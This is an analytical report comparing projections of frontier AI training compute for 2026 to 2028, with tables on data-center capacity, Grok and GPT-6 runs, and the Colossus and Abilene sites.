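Epoch AI is the main source of these projections. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects when models will pass thresholds such as 10^27 FLOP, and Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate how large a US national project could be. Outside Epoch AI, Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives a figure for each year's largest models. A crowd of forecasters answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gave a probability for a run of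 10^27 FLOP.

| Source | Published | Run size (FLOP) | Date of run | Method | Forecast or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's supply study | 2024 | 2×10^29 | 2030 | Limits on power, chips, data and latency | Ceiling |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2024 | 10^27 or more | 2025 | Clusters of over 300,000 GPUs | Ceiling |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | First above 10^27; first above 10^28 | 2026; 2027 to 2029 | Trends in spending, chips and run length | Forecast |
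| Berg and Ho | July 2025 | 2×10^29 | End of 2027 | Budget of a national project | Ceiling, if the project happens |
| Nesov's earlier estimates | 2025 | 3×10^26; 3×10^27; 4×10^28 | 2024; 2026; 2028 | Speed of the largest training systems | Ceiling |
| You, in Transformer | 2025 | 10^27, pretraining only | 2027 or later | Judgment | Forecast |
| Lee | December 2025 | 1.4×10^28 | Three months from the end of 2027 | Capacity of one Microsoft site | Ceiling |
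| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | 10^27 or more (81 percent) | Before June 2027 | Crowd forecast | Forecast |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | About 4×10^27 | Until late 2027 | Capacity of the largest site | Ceiling |
| Nesov | 2026 | 1.3×10^27; 6×10^27; 2×10^28 | 2026; 2027; 2028 | Power available for pretraining | Forecast |

Four of these analyses give only chip counts, speeds or numbers of GPT-4-size runs, so their run sizes in the table are conversions. The conversions for SemiAnalysis and the June 2026 site record assume 116 days at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. Those for Nesov's earlier estimates assume three months at 40 percent utilization.

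### Supply limits and compute thresholds

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. Its researchers considered four limits. Electric power was the tightest, since the campuses of 1 to 5 GW then under discussion would support runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. Chip manufacturing came next, at about 9×10^29. The estimate for training data ran from 6×10^28 to 2×10^32, a range too wide to be very informative. Communication delays would become a problem only above 3×10^30.

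That study made no forecast for 2026 or 2027, but it started from fourfold annual growth in training compute. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives about 4×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 1.6×10^28 at the end of 2027. Amazon's New Carlisle campus reached the low end of the study's power range early, with Epoch AI putting it at 1,037 MW of IT power by November 2026.

The threshold projection of May 2025 is closer to a formal forecast. The researchers projected the largest run by multiplying the money spent on the cluster's hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. In their median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold, and run length grows about 1.13-fold, starting from 100 days. Together these give 4.4-fold growth a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold that they wanted the scenario to continue.

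In the median scenario, the first model above 10^27 FLOP appears in 2026 and the first above 10^28 in 2028. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction, which cost around $10 billion each, and then mostly stop increasing their spending, so no model passes 10^28 until 2029. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, the first model above 10^28 appears in 2027, and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

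These scenarios are based on judgment as well as trends. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members forecast how much companies would invest in the largest training run of 2028, and the researchers chose spending paths that roughly matched the average forecast. In the first versions, the projected models together needed too much electricity in 2030, so the researchers cut the cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion.

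The projected date also depends on the starting point. Growth of 4.6 times a year from Grok 3's 4.6×10^26 FLOP would reach 10^28 in early 2027, around a year before the median scenario. The difference probably arises because the researchers estimated the size of the largest run from hardware costs and did not start from the record run, Grok 3, which was somewhat ahead of the trend.

The conservative scenario, which has $30 billion of hardware in the largest training cluster in 2030, now looks too low given spending on sites since then. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects a capital cost of $85.7 billion for that campus alone by the second quarter of 2028. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the campus cost includes buildings and Microsoft may never use the whole campus for one run, but the gap is large.

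Epoch AI's staff have made few direct forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The September 2025 article on GPT-5 predicted that growth would return to its old rate. It added that training compute could "come back with a vengeance," because companies had kept building data centers while their runs stayed small. Josh You was more specific and more cautious, telling Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would have reached 10^27 FLOP in December 2025. Both forecasts could be right if growth resumed from a lower level, or if RL made up much of total training compute.

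Josh You also told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. If he meant H100s running for three months, 200,000 would be enough only with 8-bit arithmetic. In 90 days, they would perform about 6×10^26 FLOP at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, and would just about reach 10^27 at 8 bits and 32 percent utilization.

### A national project

Berg and Ho's figure of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 is far above the others in the table for that year because it assumes a large government project. In their scenario, which they did not predict would happen, the US government pools the country's AI chips and spends 0.8 percent of GDP a year on the project. NASA received that share at the peak of the Apollo program, and today it would be about $244 billion.

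The first calculation assumes three years of such spending, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. A dollar initially buys 2.2×10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and 30 percent more each year. A 100-day run using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization then comes to 1.2×10^29 FLOP.

For a second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and got 27 million H100-equivalents, more than the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts as sold worldwide through 2025. They give 3×10^29 FLOP for this fleet, but at the utilization and precision of their first calculation it would be about 1.8×10^29. The headline figure is reasonable on either approach if the chips exist and one run can use them all.

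The argument is weaker on power. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 GW and pointed out that developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. However, they apparently multiplied the chips' rated power by the 40 percent utilization, although a chip waiting for data can still draw much of its rated power. Without that factor, the project would need 18.5 GW, about twice the new gas capacity.

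They also estimated that if the government only combined existing resources, the largest run could be four or five times as big, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. They acknowledged that increasing training compute by three orders of magnitude so quickly would leave little room for the smaller test runs that developers normally do first.

### Growth of the largest data center

Most projected ceilings on the size of training runs in 2026 and 2027 rely on Epoch AI's database of data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database covered 13 large US sites at its launch in November 2025, with about 15 percent of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By the end of March 2026, it covered 26 percent. The researchers focus on the largest sites, so they think they have found most of the record holders, though they may have missed a large facility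 outside the United States.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the largest site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. A Google site in Nebraska was the largest at the start, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. To test how much errors in the estimates could affect the result, Epoch AI randomly altered the sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles for growth were 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

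In November 2025, Epoch AI had judged that the planned sites could support fivefold annual growth in training compute. The two statements are roughly consistent because a run's compute can grow faster than the site that hosts it. If the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times as long each year, as they have since 2020, training compute can grow 4.6-fold a year with no change in utilization or in the share of the site's chips used. Runs can keep getting longer only until they reach their economic limit, which Epoch AI expects around 2027.

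The June forecast was less favorable for 2027 itself. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area, to take the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. By July 2027 the 3.3-fold trend would call for about 2.9 million. The record would then rise quickly:

| Expected date | Site | H100-equivalents |
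|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI calls the completion of QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion a return to the trend, but 3.7 million at the start of 2028 is still about 30 percent below the trend line's 5.3 million.

These dates greatly affect how large a training run could be in 2027. A 116-day run starting at Goodnight on October 1 would finish in late January 2028, so none of the larger sites could complete such a run before the end of 2027. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents can perform 3.3×10^27 to 4.4×10^27 FLOP in 116 days at 30 to 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. A run of eight or nine months could more than double that. Reaching 10^28 FLOP on one site in 2027 would therefore require a long run,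 8-bit arithmetic or both.

The industry can keep growing even if the record plateaus. In Epoch AI's June data, four sites each reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026: Colossus 2, Prometheus, OpenAI's Abilene campus and QTS Cedar Rapids. The largest site in the same data had 300,000 in July 2025. More companies could therefore attempt a run near the single-site ceiling, and a company with two such sites could try to link them. Epoch AI notes that companies have trained across several campuses only below the frontier scale.

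Later figures fit the forecast for Colossus 2 well. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center and reports that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

The plateau is less certain because Epoch AI also projected in November that Colossus 2 would grow from 946 MW to 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027. If xAI completes most of that expansion in the first half of the year, the record will rise sooner than in the June forecast.

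### How the forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin changed

The forecast for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, shows how a fairly short delay can change a projection for a particular year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the campus would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027, when its fourth building was due to open. Epoch AI called this estimate somewhat more speculative than its others. Eight days later, Lee gave a figure of more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027.

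By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity at 450,000 H100-equivalents and projected that it would rise to 890,000 in February 2027, with no further increase before April 2028. Lee had estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has 370,000 H100-equivalents in the same data, could do 23 runs a month. At that ratio, 890,000 is enough for about 55 runs a month, a quarter of the December forecast. This lowers the maximum compute for a three-month run from 1.4×10^28 to about 3.5×10^27 FLOP.

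Even 55 runs a month is a high estimate, because Lee's ratio implies about 50 percent utilization. At 35 percent, the estimate would be 39. The ratio would also be inaccurate if Epoch AI has revised its estimate for Atlanta since December.

The planned size of the campus has hardly changed. In July 2026, Epoch AI projected 4.5 million H100-equivalents and 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At Lee's ratio that is about 280 runs a month, more than the original forecast. The main change is a delay of three to six months in reaching full capacity. The delay is within the six-month margin that Epoch AI allows for sites that aren't record holders, but it moves most of the computing power out of 2027.

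The revision makes little difference to the industry-wide projection for the end of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, would be capable of about 220 GPT-4-size runs a month, almost exactly what Lee had expected from Wisconsin. The projected ceiling for the largest run by any company could therefore stay the same, with Cedar Rapids replacing Wisconsin as the site. However, any projection for OpenAI, which Epoch AI lists as a likely user of the Wisconsin campus, would have to come down.

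### What SemiAnalysis makes public

Patel and colleagues describe a commercial SemiAnalysis model with past and forecast quarterly power figures for more than 5,000 data centers. The free parts of the company's articles are less detailed. They give power and chip counts, but no forecast in FLOP for the largest training run of 2026 or 2027.

In a 2024 article on training across data centers, Patel and colleagues wrote that the largest training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year and that clusters of more than 300,000 were in the works for 2025. If those were H100s, 300,000 of them could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. The same number of GB200s could perform 2.6×10^27 FLOP. The article also predicts that OpenAI and Microsoft will be the first to have a computing system of several gigawatts, but only subscribers can read the section on how they plan to do it.

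The prediction about cluster size was close. A year later, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported that the largest working single-site cluster, excluding Google's, had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. That is fewer than 300,000 GPUs, but equivalent to about 276,000 H100s.

Patel and colleagues forecast that three Google campuses in Ohio would reach a combined 1 GW by the end of 2025, and that the company would be able to do gigawatt-scale training runs across several campuses that year. Epoch AI's data suggest that Google's sites at New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster together had about 440,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, enough for roughly 1.5×10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Google hasn't said that it trained a model on all three.

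The free half of the Colossus 2 article reports that the analysts counted 119 cooling units from aerial images in August 2025 and inferred about 200 MW of cooling, enough for 110,000 GB200s. That equals 278,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 280,000 in Epoch AI's data for the site in October. The agreement supports estimating a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, though both groups could also have used xAI's statements about its chips. The discussion of future Grok models and xAI's approach to RL is again behind the paywall.

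SemiAnalysis therefore influences public projections mostly through other people's work. Nesov's forecasts, for example, use its estimates of how much electrical power AI companies will have, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

### Nesov's estimates

Vladimir Nesov posts his projections on LessWrong, an online forum. In 2025 he estimated that the peak 16-bit speed of the largest training systems was 10^20 FLOP/s for 2024, based on 100,000 H100s, and would be 10^21 FLOP/s for 2026, based on OpenAI's 400,000 chips at Abilene. If the trend of twelvefold growth every two years continued, a 5 GW system would reach 1.2×10^22 FLOP/s in 2028, although he thought reaching that speed might take until 2030.

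His 2026 post estimates the models themselves, and also accounts for how much of its power a company will choose to give to pretraining. For every figure, he assumes three months of training with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization.

| Models of | Power for pretraining | The company's total power | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1 to 2 GW (end of 2025) | 1.3×10^27 |
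| 2027 | 1 GW | 3 to 4 GW (end of 2026) | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 10 GW (end of 2027) | 2×10^28 |

Nesov assumes that each year's models use the chips that were working at the end of the previous year. This accounts for the delay between opening a site and releasing a model, which a ceiling for a site leaves out. He also counts only the power that a company controls directly, so his figure for the end of 2026 is 3 to 4 GW, while SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel put Anthropic at 5 or 6 GW by including chips that cloud companies use to serve its models.

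For 2027, he assumes 730,000 to 930,000 Blackwell dies per gigawatt, each with a peak 8-bit speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, 830,000 dies would perform 6.5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

Two of his assumptions are high. A run that reaches 40 percent utilization at 16 bits would reach only about 32 percent at 8 bits. He also gives pretraining 15 to 33 percent of each company's power, while OpenAI's spending suggests around 15 percent of the fleet during a final run. With a 15 percent share and 32 percent utilization, the estimate for 2027 falls to about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. But his totals leave out RL, which could add a good deal.

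Nesov also works out what kind of model such a run would produce. He assumes that companies have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. With 6×10^27 FLOP, the best balance would be a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters trained on 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times as many as exist. He splits the shortfall evenly, so the company makes the model 1.32 times as large and goes through the data 1.32 times. The standard rule confirms that this uses the same compute:

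6 × 3.8×10^12 parameters × 2.64×10^14 tokens = 6×10^27 FLOP

On this account, a data shortage wouldn't stop a company from carrying out a run of that size, but it would reduce the improvement the company gets for its money. The shortfall grows to a factor of 4.5 for the models of 2028, partly because he expects them to use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token, which requires more training data.

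He has lowered his forecast for 2026. In late 2024 he expected 1 GW training systems to start producing models of 5×10^27 FLOP that year. He now forecasts 1.3×10^27 FLOP for 2026 and expects the gigawatt systems to train the models of 2027. The older figure was for 16-bit arithmetic, so the cut is larger than it looks. Abilene reached the size he had expected, but later, and he now assumes that companies train the 2026 models on the smaller systems of late 2025.

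Nesov thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably used about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. He inferred this from the hardware Anthropic could have used, so the estimate can't be used to test his method.

### The crowd forecast for 10^27 FLOP

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform run by the research organization RAND, began asking participants for the probability that a US organization will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027, and the probability that an organization elsewhere will. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the most recent available probabilities, from mid-December 2025, as 81 percent for a US organization and 55 percent for one outside the United States.

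An 81 percent chance is compatible with You's more cautious forecast, because the deadline leaves five months of 2027 and the question covers all training compute, while he was talking about pretraining.

The 55 percent looks too high. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. At 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole site for more than eight months. With 8-bit numbers, it would take a little over five months. Such a run is possible, since a Chinese company could rent chips in another country and Epoch AI's coverage is thinner outside the United States, but a probability above 50 percent seems hard to justify.

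Both probabilities also depend on what becomes public. The model must be published by May 31, 2027, so an internal model doesn't count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses the developer's statement of training compute if there is one, and otherwise waits for Epoch AI's estimate before deciding. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run, at half the threshold, as the largest known.

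Epoch AI's central estimate decides the question, regardless of its confidence label. A central estimate of 1.1×10^27 FLOP labeled "speculative" would resolve it as yes, although the true figure could be well under 10^26. An estimate of 9×10^26 FLOP would not, even if the model had used twice as much compute.

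## xAI's Colossus clusters and projected Grok runs

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, the two largest known runs of 2025, while its main cluster was a site in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1. Its second site, Colossus 2, has about four times as much computing capacity and could in principle support a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. By early December 2026 the company had announced no such run, and it was renting out a large part of both sites.

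SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing that June. The AI business, formerly xAI, is now called SpaceXAI.

### Two sites in Memphis

xAI's *Our gigafactory* recounts that outsiders expected Colossus 1 to take 24 months to build, that the company finished it in four, and that it then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100s to September 2024 and the 200,000 to February 2025. With about 30,000 GB200s added, the site had 280,000 H100-equivalents by July 2025.

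Colossus 2 has grown in larger steps. The table follows Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which the institute updated in August.

| Date | Chips added | Total H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Not given | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

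The chip counts come from a SpaceX filing, and Epoch AI compared them with overhead imagery. For June 2026, the cooling equipment appeared sufficient for about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines for about 900 MW. The site's capacity may therefore be 5 to 10 percent lower than the 946 MW in the table, which is a small error for estimates of this kind.

The projection for February 2027 is less certain. It depends on SpaceXAI completing a third building, whose roof was half finished in June, and bringing in mobile coolers, because the permanent cooling would support only about 1,390 MW.

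Musk has given dates for Colossus 2 that are much earlier than the construction supports. On January 17, 2026, he announced that it was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images suggested only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's timeline puts the site close to 1 GW of IT power five months after the announcement, and at 1.5 GW ten months later than Musk said.

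### Checking the Grok 3 and Grok 4 estimates

Epoch AI's figures of 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5×10^26 for Grok 4 rely heavily on xAI's public statements, but the hardware allows a rough check of the Grok 3 figure. About five and a half months passed between the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and the release of Grok 3. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, those chips would have needed 135 days to perform 4.6×10^26 FLOP, which fits in that period, and less time if some of the second 100,000 chips joined the run. The figure implies that xAI used most of its largest site for one model for months, a far larger share than OpenAI seems to give its own runs, judging by its spending.

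Epoch AI's estimate of the H100-hours used to train Grok 4 implies unusually high utilization if the training used 16-bit numbers, but an ordinary 29 percent if it used 8-bit numbers. The simplest explanation is that xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers.

The growth of RL is harder to pin down. xAI stated that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. The two models also seem to have had base models of the same size, about 3 trillion parameters, judging by Musk's later description of Grok 5. Suppose that Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining. If P is the pretraining compute and R is the RL compute for Grok 3, then:

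P + R = 4.6×10^26

P + 10R = 5.0×10^26

Subtracting the first line from the second gives R = 4.4×10^24, so Grok 4's RL would have taken 4.4×10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the pretraining compute. If utilization was 10 percent in RL and 35 percent in pretraining, however, RL would have taken a third as many chip-hours as pretraining.

This result is fragile because the two totals differ by less than the likely error in either. But the time between releases also limits how much RL xAI could have done, since Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. RL with as many operations as Grok 3's pretraining would have occupied 200,000 H100s for about 270 days at 10 percent utilization. Even at 20 percent, it would have taken nearly the whole interval. If Grok 4's RL came close to matching its pretraining, it probably did so in chip time, not in operations.

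### The ceiling for Colossus 2

For a run of 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds) at 30 percent utilization, the run formula gives:

1.1 million × 1.979×10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64×10^6 = 5.6×10^27 FLOP

The second number is the H100's peak 8-bit speed. At 16-bit precision and the same utilization, the total is 2.8×10^27 FLOP. The 8-bit and 16-bit totals are about 11 and 6 times Grok 4's compute, respectively. In practice, 8-bit training is only about 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit, so a team that gets 30 percent utilization at 16 bits should expect about 4.5×10^27 FLOP at 8 bits. If the site reaches 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, a 100-day run started then could reach 9.4×10^27 FLOP at 8 bits, or 4.7×10^27 at 16 bits, and finish by early summer.

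The capacity forecasts have held up well. In December 2025, Lee expected Colossus 2 to handle more than twice as many GPT-4-scale runs a month as Microsoft's Atlanta site, which could do 23. At the same number of runs per chip, Colossus 2 can now do about 68 a month.

### Chips rented to other companies

SpaceXAI shares those chips with Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). *SpaceX*, an investor's analysis by Robonomics, estimates how Anthropic's share might be split between the sites. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs, and the contract covers roughly 325,000, a figure that also appears in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, the other 95,000 must be at Colossus 2.

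Google also has a contract, under which it pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bavto (2026), for what Robonomics puts at 110,000 GPUs. The location of those GPUs is less clear. Epoch AI's August list of Colossus 2 users names only Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor (the coding company that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion), but Google's contract had not started by then.

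| Chips left for Grok at Colossus 2 | GPUs | 100-day ceiling, 8-bit | 100-day ceiling, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 440,000 | 5.6×10^27 | 2.8×10^27 |
| Without Anthropic's estimated share | 345,000 | 4.4×10^27 | 2.2×10^27 |
| Also without 110,000 for Google | 235,000 | 3.0×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |

The number of GPUs left for Grok could be smaller still. Bavto reports that early in the third quarter SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts, which run for six months from October. At Google's price, that would cover about 134,000 GPUs. If those were also at Colossus 2, Grok would have about 100,000 left, enough for 1.3×10^27 FLOP at 8-bit precision.

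Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take chips back for a large run in 2027. Using all 440,000 GPUs for 100 days would cost SpaceX $12 billion in lost rent at the rate Google pays, about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or about $5 billion at Anthropic's rate of roughly $5. The AI segment's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.6 billion.

SpaceX may have found Colossus 1 easier to give up because the site was hard to connect to its other data centers. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays in the network and mismatched chips when it tried. The rent is also large enough to be a sufficient reason by itself. Whatever the reason, a projection that adds the two sites together for one Grok run would overstate the run's maximum size by about a quarter.

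### Grok 5

SpaceX, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI do not appear to have published a FLOP figure for Grok 5. In November 2025, Musk described Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, twice the size of the base model for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026, he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5.

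SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed how many of those parameters are active, but Grok 3 offers a starting point. If the new model has the same fraction of its parameters active, its pretraining compute depends on how much more data it trains on:

| Model size | Same amount of data as Grok 3 | Data grows in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion parameters | 9×10^26 FLOP | 1.8×10^27 FLOP |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.5×10^27 FLOP | 5.1×10^27 FLOP |

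RL would add to these totals, and a model with a smaller active fraction would need less compute. The 10-trillion-parameter model with proportional data would use nearly all the compute Colossus 2 can provide in 100 days at 8-bit precision. The 6-trillion-parameter model would fit comfortably in the compute left after the Anthropic and Google contracts.

Training seven models at once also limits each one. An equal split of the 556,000 H100-equivalents of April 2026 would give each model about 80,000, enough for 4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision, which is less than Grok 4 used. SpaceXAI surely did not split them equally, and it has had time for a longer run, since SpaceX's filing described Grok 5 as already in training in May. But to train Grok 5 with 5×10^27 FLOP by December, it would have had to use over 40 percent of the computation Colossus 2 could perform from April to November.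 The most reasonable guess for Grok 5 seems to be 1×10^27 to 3×10^27 FLOP, though the unknown active fraction could put it outside that range.

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI's new chips to be "fully training large scale models" early in 2026. The first 110,000 were in place by then, but no model of the expected scale has come out. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing in early December. The company has not published a training compute figure for Grok 5, and Grok 4 remains its largest run with a public estimate.

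On November 10, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and said Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months. That would be January or February 2027, about a year late. 凤凰网 reported that Musk disclosed in December that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, RL and inference from scratch in C and C++, so chips do not seem to be the main reason for the delay. An earlier internal memo put xAI's utilization at about 11 percent, so better software could add as much usable compute to the next run as another building. At 11 percent utilization, all of Colossus 2 would perform only 2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision.

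### Turbines, permits and money

Colossus 2 opened quickly because xAI generated its own power instead of waiting for the grid. After Memphis residents objected to gas turbines, the company bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported this in 2025, so the exemption cannot cover a 2027 run, which depends on permits or other power. In its filing, SpaceX names a dedicated gas plant as the site's future main source, with more grid power over time.

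The turbines arrived faster than forecast. In 2025 the supplier Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that the number of turbines at Southaven rose from 27 (495 MW) in February 2026 to 69 (more than 1.2 GW) in July. At 1.3 watts of total power per watt of IT power, that is about enough for the current site. The expansion planned for early 2027 would need about 2 GW.

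The other doubt in 2025 was whether xAI could pay for Colossus 2, which needed tens of billions of dollars when the company had hardly any outside revenue. Joining SpaceX eased the problem but did not remove it. Tunguz calculated that SpaceX's operating cash flow covered only 12 percent of its $18.4 billion capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports $19.6 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, when AI revenue nearly tripled, partly from leases. Leasing out chips leaves fewer for Grok, but the income helps pay for new ones.

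### SpaceX's plans for 2027

In August 2026, Musk said SpaceX would "conservatively" add 6 to 8 GW of computing capacity in 2027, and possibly more than 10. It had 1.4 GW at the time, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to have 2 GW by the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. In its revenue forecast, it assumes that SpaceX rents out half of the new capacity and leaves the rest to the Grok and Cursor teams for training.

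With GB200-class chips, 4 GW (half of 8 GW) could perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. But to finish in 2027, a 100-day run would have to start by late September, before the last of the new chips arrive. The capacity would also be spread over many sites, since SpaceX would have to look across the country for land and gas, and joining those sites could be difficult, given the trouble with Colossus 1. A run that got a quarter of the 4 GW could use at most 2.6×10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, slightly less than a run on Colossus 2 could use today.

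Expected spending also looks too low for the plan. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 6 to 8 GW would cost $300 billion to $400 billion. Gerut cites analysts who forecast that SpaceX will spend about $70 billion on all capital projects in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028. Even if all of the 2028 spending went to AI, it would buy less than 4 GW.

SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help with financing and customers to pay $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, which it says would recover the cost in less than a year. Its own figures imply a payback period of 12 to 20 months before operating costs, which is still very fast. SpaceX has a record of building quickly, and SemiAnalysis expected one new building to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up. But this financing plan works only if SpaceX rents out much of the new capacity. For Grok runs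 that finish in 2027, the expansion of Colossus 2 is a safer basis for a projection than the 10 GW.

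## OpenAI's Abilene campus and the runs it could support

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is almost as large as Colossus 2. OpenAI has already trained a frontier model there, GPT-6 Astra, so the projections can be compared with an actual run. OpenAI pretrained the model, which came out in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs, and the best available estimate of its training compute is just under 10^27 FLOP. The finished campus is designed for four times as many GPUs.

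### Eight buildings

Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The dates, H100-equivalents and power figures in the table come from Epoch AI's record of the site, updated November 1. The ceiling assumes that one run uses every GPU for 116 days, at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. The last column shows when such a run could finish if it started the day the buildings opened.

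| Date | Buildings | GPUs | H100-equivalents | IT power | Ceiling (FLOP) | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 50,000 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 4.4×10^26 | January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 8.8×10^26 | April 2026 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 200,000 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 1.8×10^27 | September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 300,000 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 2.6×10^27 | January 2027 |
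| November 2026 (estimated) | 8 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 3.5×10^27 | February 2027 |

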